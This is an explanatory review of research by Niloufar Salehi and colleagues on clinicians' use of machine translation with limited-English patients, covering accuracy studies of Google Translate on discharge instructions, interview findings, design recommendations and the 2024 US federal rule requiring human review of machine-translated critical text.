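# Niloufar Salehi and colleagues on machine translation in medical settings

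## Why clinicians use machine translation and why they cannot easily check it

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text or speech by software, such as Google Translate or a large language model. For *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*, Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022) interviewed 20 doctors, nurses and midwives in the United States about how they use MT with patients who speak little English. They presented the results at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They concluded that general-purpose tools do not meet the needs of medicine, and that developers should build systems specifically for healthcare and test them in randomized trials, as drug makers test drugs.

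Niloufar Salehi is on the faculty of UC Berkeley's School of Information and studies human-computer interaction, or how people use computing systems. Nikita Mehandru is a doctoral candidate at the school who applies machine learning to health records. Samantha Robertson earned a doctorate at Berkeley under Salehi and then joined Abridge, a medical AI company, as a machine learning engineer.

Before studying hospitals, the group asked how ordinary users tell a good translation from a bad one. In *Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2021), Robertson, Deng and colleagues analyzed survey answers from 119 regular MT users, 93% of whom had encountered poor translations. Those who knew some of the target language used it to catch mistakes. Others compared the output of several tools, or translated the result back into the original language to see whether it still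 made sense. Most respondents worked in research or technology and had good English, so they are a poor guide to patients in an emergency room, but even they had trouble.

Robertson and colleagues proposed that translation tools should help people write text that translates well, help them understand the output, and adapt to context and feedback. They tried this in a prototype chatbot, TranslatorBot, which warned users when a message was very long or when a quality estimation (QE) model predicted a poor translation. QE models estimate how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with.

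In the 2022 paper, the three researchers thank the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder of research, for award IIS-2147292. This is very probably the grant described in *FAI*, a project page from the University of Maryland College of Information, which lists a total of $999,757 for 2022 to 2024. The project plans to build a bot that joins a text conversation, much as an interpreter would, and steps in when it detects a misunderstanding, which is the same idea as TranslatorBot. The money came through a program on fairness in AI that NSF runs with Amazon. Marine Carpuat, the computer scientist who leads the Maryland team, told the University of Maryland that translation belongs in such a program because immigrants may have no choice but to use MT for important decisions.

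### Patients, interpreters and the note that goes home

Limited English proficiency (LEP) is the US term for speaking, reading or understanding English less than very well. Research cited in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) found that patients with LEP understand their appointments and medicines poorly and suffer more medication errors.

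The usual remedy is a medical interpreter, a trained person who conveys speech between clinician and patient, in the room or by phone or video. A translator does the same for written text. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* reviews earlier studies which found that trained interpreters are more accurate than relatives who step in, and that patients do better with trained interpreters. Most US hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, but Taira and colleagues write that hospitals often have no way to get a written translation while the patient is still in the building.

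That matters most for discharge instructions, the written note that tells a patient leaving hospital about the diagnosis, medicines, follow-up and warning signs. Some of the note is generic, and many electronic record systems have ready-made sheets in several languages on common complaints such as a chest cold, which a doctor can print quickly. The rest is specific to the patient. Taira and colleagues give the example of telling a patient to come to the eye clinic at 8 on Thursday and bring the records from another hospital. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, mention step-by-step changes to a dose. Nobody can translate these instructions in advance because the doctor writes them for each patient.

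A doctor with no translator available can use a free tool to translate a paragraph of English in seconds. Taira and colleagues report that Google Translate has become the usual source of written translations in some hospital systems. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which almost a third of local health departments had used machine translation on written materials because they could not afford professionals. The clinicians Mehandru and colleagues interviewed described similar pressures in conversations with patients when an interpreter was slow to come or could not be found.

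### A user who cannot read the output

Most schemes for making medical AI safe rely on a competent person to check the software's output. If a program flags a shadow on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the film and disagree. Explanations of a model's reasoning and rules about human oversight both depend on that check. Mehandru and colleagues point out that machine translation removes it, because the person who needs the translation usually doesn't know the other language well enough to judge it.

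Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) address this problem in a position paper, *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, using the same 20 interviews as their case study. They want users to rely on MT when its output is good enough and reject it when it is not, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

Back-translation, which means translating the output back into the original language, is an unreliable check because it is a second translation with errors of its own. A doctor who reads no Chinese can read the English that comes back, but that English may be strange even when the Chinese is sound, or sensible when the Chinese is wrong. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing the back-translation raised people's trust in the system but did not help them find or fix poor translations. They warn that extra information of any kind can raise trust, even when its content should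 make the user suspicious.

Other researchers have offered users a numerical quality score, highlighted keywords or two alternative translations. In laboratory studies, some of these aids made people feel that they understood more, but Deng and colleagues found that the studies had not established whether they actually did.

Improvements in machine translation have made some errors harder to notice, because users no longer have clumsy wording to warn them. Neural MT, which Google and others now use, is especially good at producing fluent sentences, even when they get the meaning wrong. Deng and colleagues cite a pilot study in which fluent but inadequate translations did little to reduce users' trust. In a hospital, the fluency reassures the patient, who can read the Spanish translation but perhaps not the English original. The doctor can read the English but perhaps not the Spanish, so neither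 of them can compare the two texts.

Errors also get rarer as systems improve, so users have less reason to stay alert, and developers may see less need to warn them. Deng and colleagues think it is a mistake to relax in high-stakes settings, where one bad sentence can outweigh hundreds of good ones. They cite a 2017 case in which Facebook's built-in translator turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. They also worry about users who switch languages. MT is usually worse for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training software, but nothing on the screen shows this, and a nurse who has had good results in Spanish may trust those translations just as much.

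Professional advice has not solved the problem. In 2018 MDDUS, a British medical defence organization, recommended "extreme caution" in *Doctors warned on using Google Translate in consultations* and mentioned the risk of litigation. Mehandru and colleagues call such guidance vague. It is unclear how a clinician can be cautious about a text in a language they don't know, except by not using the tool.

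*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) points out that a general-purpose large language model may translate as one hidden step in a larger task, so users may not know they are relying on a translation. The paper also warns of the opposite mistake, where people avoid MT that would have helped them. This matters in a hospital, where the alternative to a flawed translation is sometimes no translation.

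### What accuracy studies had found by 2022

Mehandru and colleagues could draw on several studies of how often machine translation makes errors. All of them tested older versions of Google Translate, and newer systems have done better on some of the same tasks.

In 2014 Sumant Patil and Patrick Davies, of Nottingham Children's Hospital in England, used Google Translate to translate ten medical phrases into 26 languages and had native speakers translate the results back into English. Only 57.7% of the translations were correct, according to the limbic's *Google translate not great* (2014). The two doctors advised against ever using the tool to obtain consent for surgery. Scientific American's *When Patient and Doc Speak Different Languages, Google Translate Can Help--or Hinder* reports that accuracy was 74% for Western European languages, 46% for Asian languages and 45% for African languages.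 "Your wife is stable" was often translated as a statement that she could not fall over.

Mehandru and colleagues quote the 45% figure in their introduction, but it rests on little evidence. It covers ten phrases in two African languages, or 20 translations, of which nine were correct. Google also replaced its translation algorithm a few years later, so the figure describes software that clinicians were no longer using in 2022.

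Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate's new algorithm on 100 discharge notes that emergency doctors had typed freely, 647 sentences in all. They used it to translate the notes into Spanish and Chinese, and bilingual translators put the output back into English. Two clinicians then judged whether each sentence kept its content, and a third settled disagreements. The translations were accurate for 92% of the sentences in Spanish and 81% in Chinese.

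Clinicians also rated the mistranslated sentences for potential harm. They judged that 2% of all 647 sentences could have caused clinically significant harm or worse when translated into Spanish, and 8% when translated into Chinese. Readers often misstate these figures. M3 India, a news site for doctors, presented them as shares of the mistranslated sentences, and the wording in Mehandru and colleagues makes the same mistake easy. The actual shares of mistranslated sentences that could have caused such harm are 28% in Spanish (15 of 53) and 40% in Chinese (50 of 125).

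Percentages of sentences also understate the risk to a patient, because a patient takes home a whole note. In Chinese, 100 notes contained 50 potentially harmful sentences, or one for every two notes, which is far above the 8% rate for sentences. This isn't an estimate for the average patient, because the errors may have clustered in fewer than half the notes and the team deliberately picked extra notes with medication changes.

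The best-known example is the instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient had spoken to the kidney doctor. In clinical English, to hold a medicine is to stop taking it. Machine translation rendered the instruction as "keep taking" the medicine in Chinese and "keep" the medicine in Spanish, and the raters judged both versions potentially life-threatening. The original has no technical or misspelled words, so a doctor proofreading it would have seen nothing to fix.

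Proofreading the English can prevent some translation errors, and it is one of the few checks a clinician can make without knowing the other language. When Khoong and colleagues analyzed the features of the English sentences together, only spelling and grammar errors predicted an inaccurate translation, with odds about 2.6 times higher in both Spanish and Chinese. One doctor had typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", which was translated as a patch on the back in Spanish and a spot in Chinese. An English reader would have corrected the slip without noticing it.

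Taira and colleagues tested seven languages, not only Spanish and Chinese. They used Google Translate on 20 instructions common in their own emergency department in Los Angeles County. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in healthcare or as interpreters, explained in English what each translation meant. The table shows the share of translations that kept the meaning of the instructions, alongside the earlier results.

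| Language | Khoong and colleagues | Taira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92% | 94% |
| Tagalog | not tested | 90% |
| Korean | not tested | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 81% | 81.7% |
| Vietnamese | not tested | 77.5% |
| Farsi | not tested | 67.5% |
| Armenian | not tested | 55% |

An Armenian translation turned a note about taking ibuprofen for pain into an instruction to take an anti-tank missile. That error is obvious, but a less obvious one in Chinese replaced Coumadin, a blood thinner, with soybean, so a patient who should have stopped the drug was told to stop eating soybeans. The Armenian percentage comes from two volunteers and 40 judgments, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 71%. It supports little beyond the claim that Armenian did much worse than Spanish.

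### Similar results, different advice

The two studies' numbers nearly match where they overlap. Yet Elaine Khoong told reporters, "We cautiously support its use" (M3 India), while Taira and colleagues wrote that emergency departments should not rely on Google Translate for patient instructions.

The range of languages is part of the explanation. Khoong and colleagues had tested two languages, with tolerable results, and gave advice about those two. Taira and colleagues work in a department where Armenian and Farsi are common, and they were judging a tool that doctors there would use whatever language a patient spoke.

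The teams also compared machine translation with different alternatives. Khoong compared it with giving the patient nothing in their own language, and by that standard it looks useful. Taira and colleagues compared it with what they regard as best practice, in which the patient gets the instructions in English, an interpreter goes through them aloud, and the clinician asks the patient to explain them back in their own words, a method called teach-back.

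Khoong and colleagues also wanted the English text on the page, with an automated warning about the translation, and they wanted patients to read the translation while someone explained the instructions aloud. The teams disagree only about whether a machine-translated page should go home as well. The case for sending it is that people forget what they hear, and an English sheet is little use in a house where nobody reads English. But a patient is likely to follow a wrong sentence in their own language, and a general warning doesn't identify which sentence is wrong.

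For Spanish, Khoong's position looks stronger, provided that the spoken explanation actually takes place. For Armenian, the evidence is limited but strongly supports the other position. Neither team gave the same sentences to human translators, so nobody knew in 2022 how many of these errors a professional would also have made.

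## What twenty clinicians said

Mehandru and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians to learn when doctors decide to use machine translation and how they cope with being unable to read the result, which accuracy studies don't measure. The semi-structured interviews were held by video and lasted between 20 and 45 minutes each. Besides background and demographic questions, the interviewers asked five open questions about machine translation and followed up on whatever the clinician raised.

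The team found participants by snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others they know. Eight of the 20 worked in family medicine and seven in obstetrics and gynecology. The other five worked in cardiology, nephrology, orthopedic surgery, trauma surgery and emergency medicine, one in each. Their workplaces ranged from private practices to county and academic hospitals. The results therefore come mostly from two fields that involve a lot of intimate conversation. The accuracy studies by Khoong's and Taira's teams concern emergency departments, but only one interviewee specialized in emergency medicine.

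Mehandru labeled passages in the transcripts by topic and grouped the labels into themes, which all three researchers discussed regularly. This is a normal method for exploratory work, but the paper mentions no second coder, so readers can't tell whether someone else would have sorted the passages the same way. Because of a pilot with a few physicians, the team also gave Google Translate as an example. This made the questions clearer, but it may partly explain why nearly all the stories about software involve that product.

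### Why communication broke down

Clinicians regarded medical interpreters as the best option and complained mostly about the time they take. Many said that an interpreter could double the length of a visit. An obstetrician-gynecologist described patients who get a 20-minute appointment when they need twice that, and a nephrologist did not think it worth calling an interpreter for one or two short questions. No interpreter was available at some hours or for some languages and dialects, so the clinic had to reschedule the patient or manage without one.

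Even with an interpreter, clinicians often could not tell why a patient had misunderstood. One obstetrician-gynecologist said English-speaking patients also come back insisting nobody told them something she had clearly explained. When the patient speaks another language, the same confusion may come from a mistranslation or from a medical term the patient would not know in any language, and a better translation would fix only the mistranslation.

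Patients also say yes when they have not understood. A nurse-midwife attributed this partly to hierarchy and the position of immigrants, especially undocumented ones, but added that English speakers do it too. Some patients assured the doctor they understood the plan, then told a nurse they had doubts. Others did not want to take up the doctor's time. Some clinics employ cultural navigators, who usually come from the patient's community and can help with the language and explain the patient's beliefs to staff.

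In the paper's most troubling case, a family physician at a county hospital had diagnosed HIV in a pregnant woman who spoke Russian. The woman's husband had to know, but she wanted nobody else to find out and refused an interpreter. The doctor used no translation software either. During the delivery, she could not explain that she was giving the mother antiretrovirals, the drugs that suppress HIV, or that she would take the baby away to give it the same drugs and draw its blood. Mehandru and colleagues present this as an example of a cultural barrier. They do not explore whether the patient might have preferred translation software to a stranger.

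Interpreters make mistakes too. One doctor who understands a lot of Spanish said she sometimes has to correct her interpreter, and this makes her worry about languages she doesn't know. For several clinicians, the difference between an interpreter and software was who would take the blame for a mistake. The nephrologist would have used an interpreter to obtain consent because "nobody would back me up" over a Google Translate error. Having an interpreter in the consent conversation gives the clinician some protection, even if the clinician cannot judge the interpreting any better than the software's output.

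### How they chose between a person and a machine

The decision depended mainly on whether the clinician knew some of the patient's language and on how much was at stake.

Clinicians with some knowledge of a language used Google Translate much like a dictionary. One obstetrician-gynecologist, who speaks Spanish, looked up words when counseling a patient on a subject that had not come up for a while. The doctor could tell whether the Spanish was right, and avoided the tool for other languages because checking the output was impossible. This is the safest use of machine translation in the interviews because it is the only one in which the user can read the output.

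Clinicians also used machine translation for short questions. A family physician recalled using it to ask hospital patients, when no interpreter was available, whether they were in pain, comfortable or nauseous. Deng and colleagues report that clinicians thought the tools were suitable only for quick, simple exchanges because the tools miss body language. One clinician also mentioned dialect, slang, tone and sarcasm.

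Clinicians used MT for longer conversations only as a last resort. The same family physician described waiting on hold for 15 minutes at six in the morning, realizing that nobody would answer, and turning to Google Translate out of "sheer desperation". Another was looking after a Russian-speaking man on a Sunday and could not reach an interpreter. The doctor typed an explanation into Google Translate and showed him the screen, and he replied by speaking or typing.

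When patients had to give consent, clinicians insisted on an interpreter, even if it took a long time. A surgeon described explaining an operation to a patient while an interpreter took part and the patient's husband listened on her cell phone, because COVID restrictions kept him out of the clinic.

The clinicians largely equated high stakes with consent, and therefore with legal risk. Taking a medical history therefore counted as low-stakes, and they were readier to use MT for it. But a history includes allergies, current medicines and past reactions, and a mistranslated answer about penicillin could kill someone. The paper does not address this weakness in the clinicians' classification. *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, a later review of earlier studies, cites the interviews when it lists history-taking among "lower-stake interactions".

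### Four ways to check

Mehandru and colleagues identify four tactics that clinicians used to make sure they and their patients understood each other.

The simplest strategy was to use everyday English instead of medical terms. Clinicians did this both for interpreters, who may not know the jargon, and for software, which they knew had not been built for medicine. Plain wording makes errors less likely but doesn't help clinicians detect the ones that occur. Plain words can also be ambiguous, as the instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine shows.

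The second tactic was back-translation. An obstetrician-gynecologist handling urgent cases stopped the interpreter after every two or three sentences and asked exactly what the patient had heard and how much they had understood. Frequent checks catch errors before the conversation builds on them.

The interpreter in this example is a person who can explain a choice of words or admit to having left something out, while software back-translation only produces another text. The distinction got lost in later work. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, a report on an experiment with 65 physicians, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) cite the interviews when they describe running a translation back through the same system as a common habit among users, including physicians. Physicians may well do this, but the interviews contain no example of it.

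The third tactic was to use gestures, drawings and writing. A family physician whose clinic could not find an interpreter for Marshallese, the language of the Marshall Islands, mimed and drew what she meant, then had patients mime and draw what they had understood. This was slow and worked only for things people can act out or draw, but it is the only check in the paper that needs neither an interpreter nor a shared language. In the other example, which is less relevant to translation, a midwife and a deaf patient wrote notes to each other for a whole visit because the video on the clinic's interpreting tablet had failed.

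Finally, clinicians watched patients' reactions and used teach-back. One obstetrician-gynecologist became suspicious when she gave bad news and the patient's face did not change. She could also tell that the interpreter had added something if one short sentence turned into two minutes of talk. An orthopedic surgeon ended every conversation by asking patients whether they understood and whether they could explain the plan. If there was a gap, the surgeon explained again or found someone to help. Asking patients whether they understand reveals little because they so readily say yes, so the request to explain is the more useful check.

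Most of these checks depend on a human interpreter. A clinician cannot question Google Translate about its choice of words, and the length of its output reveals little about what it added. Teach-back can work with software, but the same system then has to translate the patient's answer, and it may garble a correct answer or hide the error in a wrong one. The four tactics are good evidence of how careful clinicians work with interpreters, but for using MT safely they are mostly suggestions that still needed testing.

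According to Deng and colleagues, the clinicians interviewed generally agreed that patients should sometimes hold the translation tool themselves, so they can type their symptoms and questions instead of waiting for the clinician to ask. This might produce a fuller medical history. It would also give more control to patients who are reluctant to interrupt a doctor, but it would not help those who can't read or type.

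### How common the practice is

The paper is inconsistent about how many of the 20 clinicians had used MT. It reports that 19 of them used Google Translate to check medical words in a language they partly knew, but shortly afterwards it states that "a handful" had used translation systems before. Perhaps nearly everyone had looked up a word and only a few had held a conversation through the software, but the paper does not make that distinction. The position paper fits the lower number better. It says that "some" clinicians used MT only for languages they partly knew, and that "a few" others used it when short of time or without an interpreter line. The figure of 19 out of 20 is therefore not reliable as a usage rate.

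Even a consistent count would not have shown how common the practice is, because people recruited through acquaintances may share an employer, a city or an interest in the subject. In their 2023 paper, Mehandru and colleagues nevertheless cite the interviews as evidence that clinicians frequently use MT for tasks such as translating discharge instructions. The 2022 paper mentions written discharge instructions in its introduction, but none of the clinicians it quotes describes translating them by machine.

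The best numbers come from Britain. Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, surveyed 2,520 people working in health and social care, law, the emergency services and the police. A third had used MT at work. Among those who said they worked in medicine or healthcare, the rate works out at about 36%. Of everyone who had used it, only 40%, or roughly 13% of all those surveyed, had done so at least once a month over the past year.

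Vieira's results match the interviews in several ways. Among MT users, 96% used Google Translate, and the most common purpose was talking to someone in the same room. About 72% said that no workplace training had ever mentioned MT. But few users were like the Spanish-speaking doctor checking a word. The language they needed most was Polish, which not many of them spoke.

Most users were nonetheless happy with the tools. About 81% agreed that MT had worked well for their purposes, and only 11% thought it involved more risks than benefits. These figures help explain why people keep using MT, but they are weak evidence that the translations were right.

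The survey has its own limits. Vieira recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays members to answer questionnaires, so the sample favors people who are comfortable online. Some respondents seemed to confuse MT with apps that connect the user to a human interpreter, which is partly why Vieira discarded 76 unclear answers from the main questionnaire. The British health service has its own interpreting arrangements and official advice, so the American rate could be higher or lower.

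Mehandru and colleagues report that, of the 65 US physicians in the 2023 experiment, 17% used Google Translate monthly when writing discharge instructions and 14% used it more often, from every two weeks to several times a week. Together, these groups included about 20 doctors. The physicians were a convenience sample, chosen because they were available and willing, and 45% of them saw patients with limited English every day. Some American doctors therefore regularly translate discharge instructions by machine, but the rate among all doctors is probably lower.

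Results also depend heavily on the question asked. *Healthcare providers’ use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings*, a survey in Germany and Romania, found that 82.8% of participants had used Google Translate. That figure includes anyone who had ever used the tool, so the rate of regular use could be much lower.

Some use probably goes unreported. In *Doctors Often Turn to Google Translate to Talk to Patients*, the journalist Katie Palmer quotes Elaine Khoong as saying that doctors use the tool "under the table" because health systems discourage it. Hospitals can't count how often staff use it on their own phones, and in Britain 58% of the users had used a personal device.

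None of these studies measures how often MT harms patients. The clinicians quoted in the 2022 paper describe no injury caused by MT, but this is weak reassurance. If a patient follows a mistranslated instruction at home, the patient and the doctor may never learn why the treatment failed.

### What patients might add

Mehandru and colleagues interviewed no patients, and they acknowledge that researchers studying medical MT have too often listened to clinicians instead. Their findings therefore lack patients' own accounts of what they meant when, for example, they nodded at a doctor.

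For *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 patient navigators, who accompany Spanish-speaking patients to appointments, interpret for them, or help them with forms and technology. All of the navigators support patients in Illinois, according to Language Interaction Lab's *Better translation won't improve health AI for immigrants*, a summary by the same team. Each navigator reacted to six storyboards, short comic strips in which a patient has a problem and tries an AI tool.

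Several navigators were familiar with patients nodding along without understanding. One said that patients treat both the doctor and the interpreter as authorities, nod, and often leave saying they did not understand. She had learned to step in by reminding patients of questions they had mentioned to her earlier. The interpreters at her clinic could not step in, because they had to translate word for word even when they noticed a misunderstanding.

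She also described parents who sleep beside their babies but tell the doctor they use a crib because they know that is the expected answer. These parents could pass a teach-back test because they understand the advice, even though they do not intend to follow it. Better translation would not reveal that.

The navigators described language problems that the clinicians had barely mentioned. Some patients from Guatemala speak a Mayan language such as Q'anjob'al but ask for a Spanish interpreter because one is easier to get. Most of the Spanish interpreters the navigators had met came from Mexico, and even words for the stomach or chest can vary between countries. A clinician who selects "Spanish" in a translation app may therefore choose the wrong language without knowing it.

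Reading was another obstacle. One navigator made a picture flyer with a code that families could scan to hear the information in Q'anjob'al, but many did not know how to scan it. Privacy was also a concern. Most navigators said their clients would tell an AI tool about symptoms but would hesitate to give a phone number or address, often for fear of immigration enforcement. One thought the families he worked with rarely worried about this.

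Huang and colleagues chose navigators over patients because they worried about taking information from a vulnerable group and giving little back, and because patients might not speak openly to a lead researcher from outside their community. These are serious reasons, but the evidence is still secondhand. Navigators mostly meet people who have sought help, and the storyboards show what navigators expect of AI, not what patients do with it. The lab's headline is also stronger than its interviews support, since the navigators agreed that on-demand translation could help when no interpreter is available.

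Two studies did ask families directly, and both found that they were already using MT on their own. *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* draws on interviews with 22 clinicians who treat children and 20 caregivers who spoke 11 languages between them. The caregivers relied on Google Translate for forms before a visit, instructions after it and messages from the clinic. *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* reports that Spanish-speaking caregivers used translation software to read their online medical records or asked relatives, including their children, to translate them. All 20 caregivers in that study wanted the records in their own language. When a hospital bans MT and sends a family home with an English page, the family may translate it by machine anyway, with no clinician there to notice a mistake.

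## What the paper recommended and what US rules now require

Mehandru and colleagues end their paper with six recommendations for designers of medical translation systems, most of which come fairly directly from the interviews.

Salehi and colleagues want systems to account for dialect. Clinicians sometimes could not find an interpreter for a patient's dialect, and existing software does not show which dialect it produces or whether it uses that dialect consistently. Full support would be hard for dialects with little written text, but labeling the output as, say, Mexican Spanish would be much easier and would show clinicians when to be careful.

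They also recommend combining neural MT with sentences that professionals have translated in advance. Existing phrase-based tools offer only a fixed list of such sentences. The interviews support this idea only indirectly. Clinicians worried that general-purpose software would get medical terms wrong, but the evidence that clinicians and patients prefer phrase-based tools comes from earlier studies. Questions about symptoms and medical history are fairly standard, so a list can cover many of them, though it will cover patients' answers less well.

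The third recommendation is to allow for people who partly know the language, like the clinicians who looked up single words. Patients who understand everyday English but not medical jargon could translate only the difficult passages in their online records. People who know some of both languages could also report mistakes to the system.

The team wants tools to help people check understanding, as clinicians did with teach-back. Translation apps have conversation modes, but nobody designed them for this. Clarifying questions are especially hard because a word translated into Spanish may come back into English as a different word, so a patient who asks about it may seem to be asking about something else.

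Mehandru and colleagues suggest pictures and audio to help patients who read poorly. One physician who had worked on medical missions abroad sent patients WhatsApp recordings about what to do after leaving the hospital. Software could translate such recordings, which would also help speakers of languages with no written form. The researchers admit that the interviews covered literacy only briefly.

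Finally, the researchers call for transparent safety standards and for tools that alert clinicians during use when they seem to be breaking a guideline and offer a way to fix the problem. Clinicians had learned some of Google Translate's limits with little help from the product. The researchers do not propose the guidelines themselves or an error rate that would make a tool unacceptable.

### An illustration

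This invented example shows how several of these ideas could work together. A doctor types, "Hold your lisinopril until the kidney clinic calls. Bring the notebook with your blood pressure readings." Lisinopril is a blood pressure drug.

The tool has no approved sentence that uses "hold" in this sense. It offers "Stop taking this medicine until the clinic calls you", which has a professional translation and a space for the drug's name. The doctor accepts, and the tool marks the sentence as professionally translated. No approved sentence matches the one about the notebook, so the tool translates it with neural MT and flags the result.

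Before the doctor prints the page, the tool suggests a teach-back question from the approved list: "Which medicine will you stop taking? Please show me." The patient answers by pointing to a bottle, so the doctor can check the answer without knowing the patient's language.

The flag is less useful than the question because it shows only that nobody has checked the sentence about the notebook, not whether the sentence is wrong. The doctor could reword it to match an approved sentence, ask an interpreter or accept the risk. A mistake in a dose that changes every three days could do a lot of harm, unlike a mistake about the notebook, and unusual instructions like that are also the least likely to be on an approved list.

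### Trials and endorsement

The paper's discussion makes another recommendation, omitted from the closing list, that a hospital board or medical society vet and endorse any translation tool. Clinicians repeatedly said they wanted this. Mehandru and colleagues write that such an endorsement typically signals a randomized trial and a peer-reviewed publication. This is optimistic, because a hospital board can approve software on much weaker evidence.

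The team makes a stronger case for the trials themselves. Earlier studies had measured accuracy, the potential harm of errors, user satisfaction, or whether a clinician reached the right diagnosis in a role play. The researchers want developers to show acceptable accuracy first and then run randomized trials to test whether the tool improves patients' health.

Such trials would be difficult. If serious injuries from mistranslation are rare, a trial would need very many patients to detect a difference. Researchers could hardly justify withholding an available interpreter, and a trial held only when no interpreter is available would not show how MT compares with an interpreter. Developers also update their software, so the results might describe a version that hospitals no longer use. Researchers could partly solve this by repeating the accuracy tests after each update.

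### Two people can share a misunderstanding

Mehandru and colleagues base several recommendations on a distinction from communication theory. In the monological model, a speaker has a meaning in mind and sends it to a listener, so a translation tool succeeds if its output matches the input. In the dialogical model, the speaker and listener create the meaning together as they ask, answer and correct each other, so a tool succeeds if both people end up with the same understanding, even if they need several attempts.

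In *Understanding and Being Understood*, a paper from the same 2022 conference, Robertson and Díaz show why the difference matters. They asked 19 pairs of people to act out conversations about housing or work in a text chat that ran through Google Translate. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. Afterward, the researchers showed participants the original messages beside the translations.

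In one chat, a parent told a prospective nanny about a child's cashew allergy and asked whether he had experience with allergies. The nanny, who was reading in Igbo, thought the child was stubborn. He said he could handle it, and the parent took this as reassurance about the allergy. He believed he had understood everything until he saw the transcript. If the parent had asked what he would do if the child ate a cashew, as in teach-back, his answer would probably have exposed the mistake.

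Participants often noticed that something was wrong but did not try to fix it. They ignored the confusing part in 60 messages, guessed the meaning in 21 and asked for clarification in 20. These counts are rough because the researchers relied on what participants mentioned afterward. Ignoring a problem kept the conversation going, but it could leave both people thinking they had understood each other.

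Participants also blamed each other for the software's mistakes. A tenant politely asked when someone could fix the ceiling, but the translation the landlord received was "please hurry up". Another participant kept simplifying a request until it sounded like an order. Clinicians who use short, plain sentences may run the same risk.

Robertson and Díaz suggest letting either person mark a message as unclear and providing professionally translated requests such as "Please say that another way." They also want the interface to remind people that software is translating, so they blame each other less. The ideas are sensible, but the study did not test them. The participants were acting, and nearly all those writing in other languages also knew English well, which helped them guess what a bad translation meant. Patients might find it harder to recover from an error, although a doctor in the same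 room can at least see their confusion.

### Is no translation better than a wrong one?

Mehandru and colleagues write that when the stakes are high, it is often better to give no translation than an incorrect one. Clinicians, though, usually have to choose without knowing whether the translation is correct.

Whether using MT is better than using nothing depends on the probability of a harmful error (*p*), the harm it would cause (*H*) and the benefit of a translation without such an error (*B*). MT is better if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*. If *p* is 5%, for example, giving no translation is better only if the harm is more than 19 times the benefit.

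The paper's own cases mostly support trying machine translation. The doctor who asked hospital patients about pain and nausea could watch their reactions and ask again, so a mistake would probably have done little harm. The doctor who mimed instructions to Marshallese speakers had no translation and called the situation "nuts". In the case of the pregnant woman with HIV, silence had serious consequences too, though she might have refused translation software as well.

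The claim is more convincing for written instructions about medicines, which patients follow at home. Even then, a tool that withholds a doubtful sentence should offer an alternative, such as a call to an interpreter.

The researchers also warn that new technology takes money and staff time, which could leave even less for patients with LEP. Clinics with few resources need language support most because they have the fewest interpreters, but their patients would also suffer most from errors, especially those who speak low-resource languages.

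A hospital might sometimes do more good by spending the money on interpreters. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) cites a 2017 study in which better access to interpreters during hospital stays reduced readmissions, for an estimated net saving of $161,404 per month for a hospital. Mehandru and colleagues add that translation software cannot replace cultural navigators, because patients may distrust a clinician or find a subject shameful even when the translation is perfect. They want developers to make this clear to hospitals.

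### The federal rule on machine translation

The US government took a stricter approach than the paper. In August 2022, about six weeks after the conference, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed new rules on language access, according to the American Translators Association's *New Proposed Rule on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act* (2022). HHS had reviewed the research on MT and concluded that its error rates were too high for use in health settings, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*.

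The final rule came out in May 2024. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in healthcare, including discrimination based on national origin. Youdelman and de Kervor write that it covers virtually every organization in the US health system.

The provision on MT is 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), which appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online collection of regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

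- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Most discharge instructions would meet at least one condition. The instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine arguably meets all three.

A doctor who speaks some Spanish does not count as a qualified translator. HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to healthcare organizations, explains that translators must have demonstrated their proficiency and that a person's own opinion of it is not enough. The rule also forbids hospitals from relying on unqualified staff to speak with patients in another language. The paper's idea of supporting clinicians who partly know a language therefore has limited legal use. Software could help a qualified bilingual doctor find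 a word, but it would not replace the required proof of proficiency.

The rule's text contains no emergency exception for MT, but HHS discusses emergencies in its official explanation of the rule. HHS says that if an emergency medical technician has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help, it may be reasonable to use MT while someone finds an interpreter. A qualified human translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. HHS applies this to speech as well as writing, but a translator can check a spoken exchange only if the device keeps a record. When a text does not require review, HHS recommends warning the patient that it may contain errors.

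Asking patients about nausea at six in the morning is not obviously an emergency, but HHS can consider the time and place when it judges whether a hospital took reasonable steps. It might be more lenient with a small rural hospital at midnight than with a large city hospital at noon.

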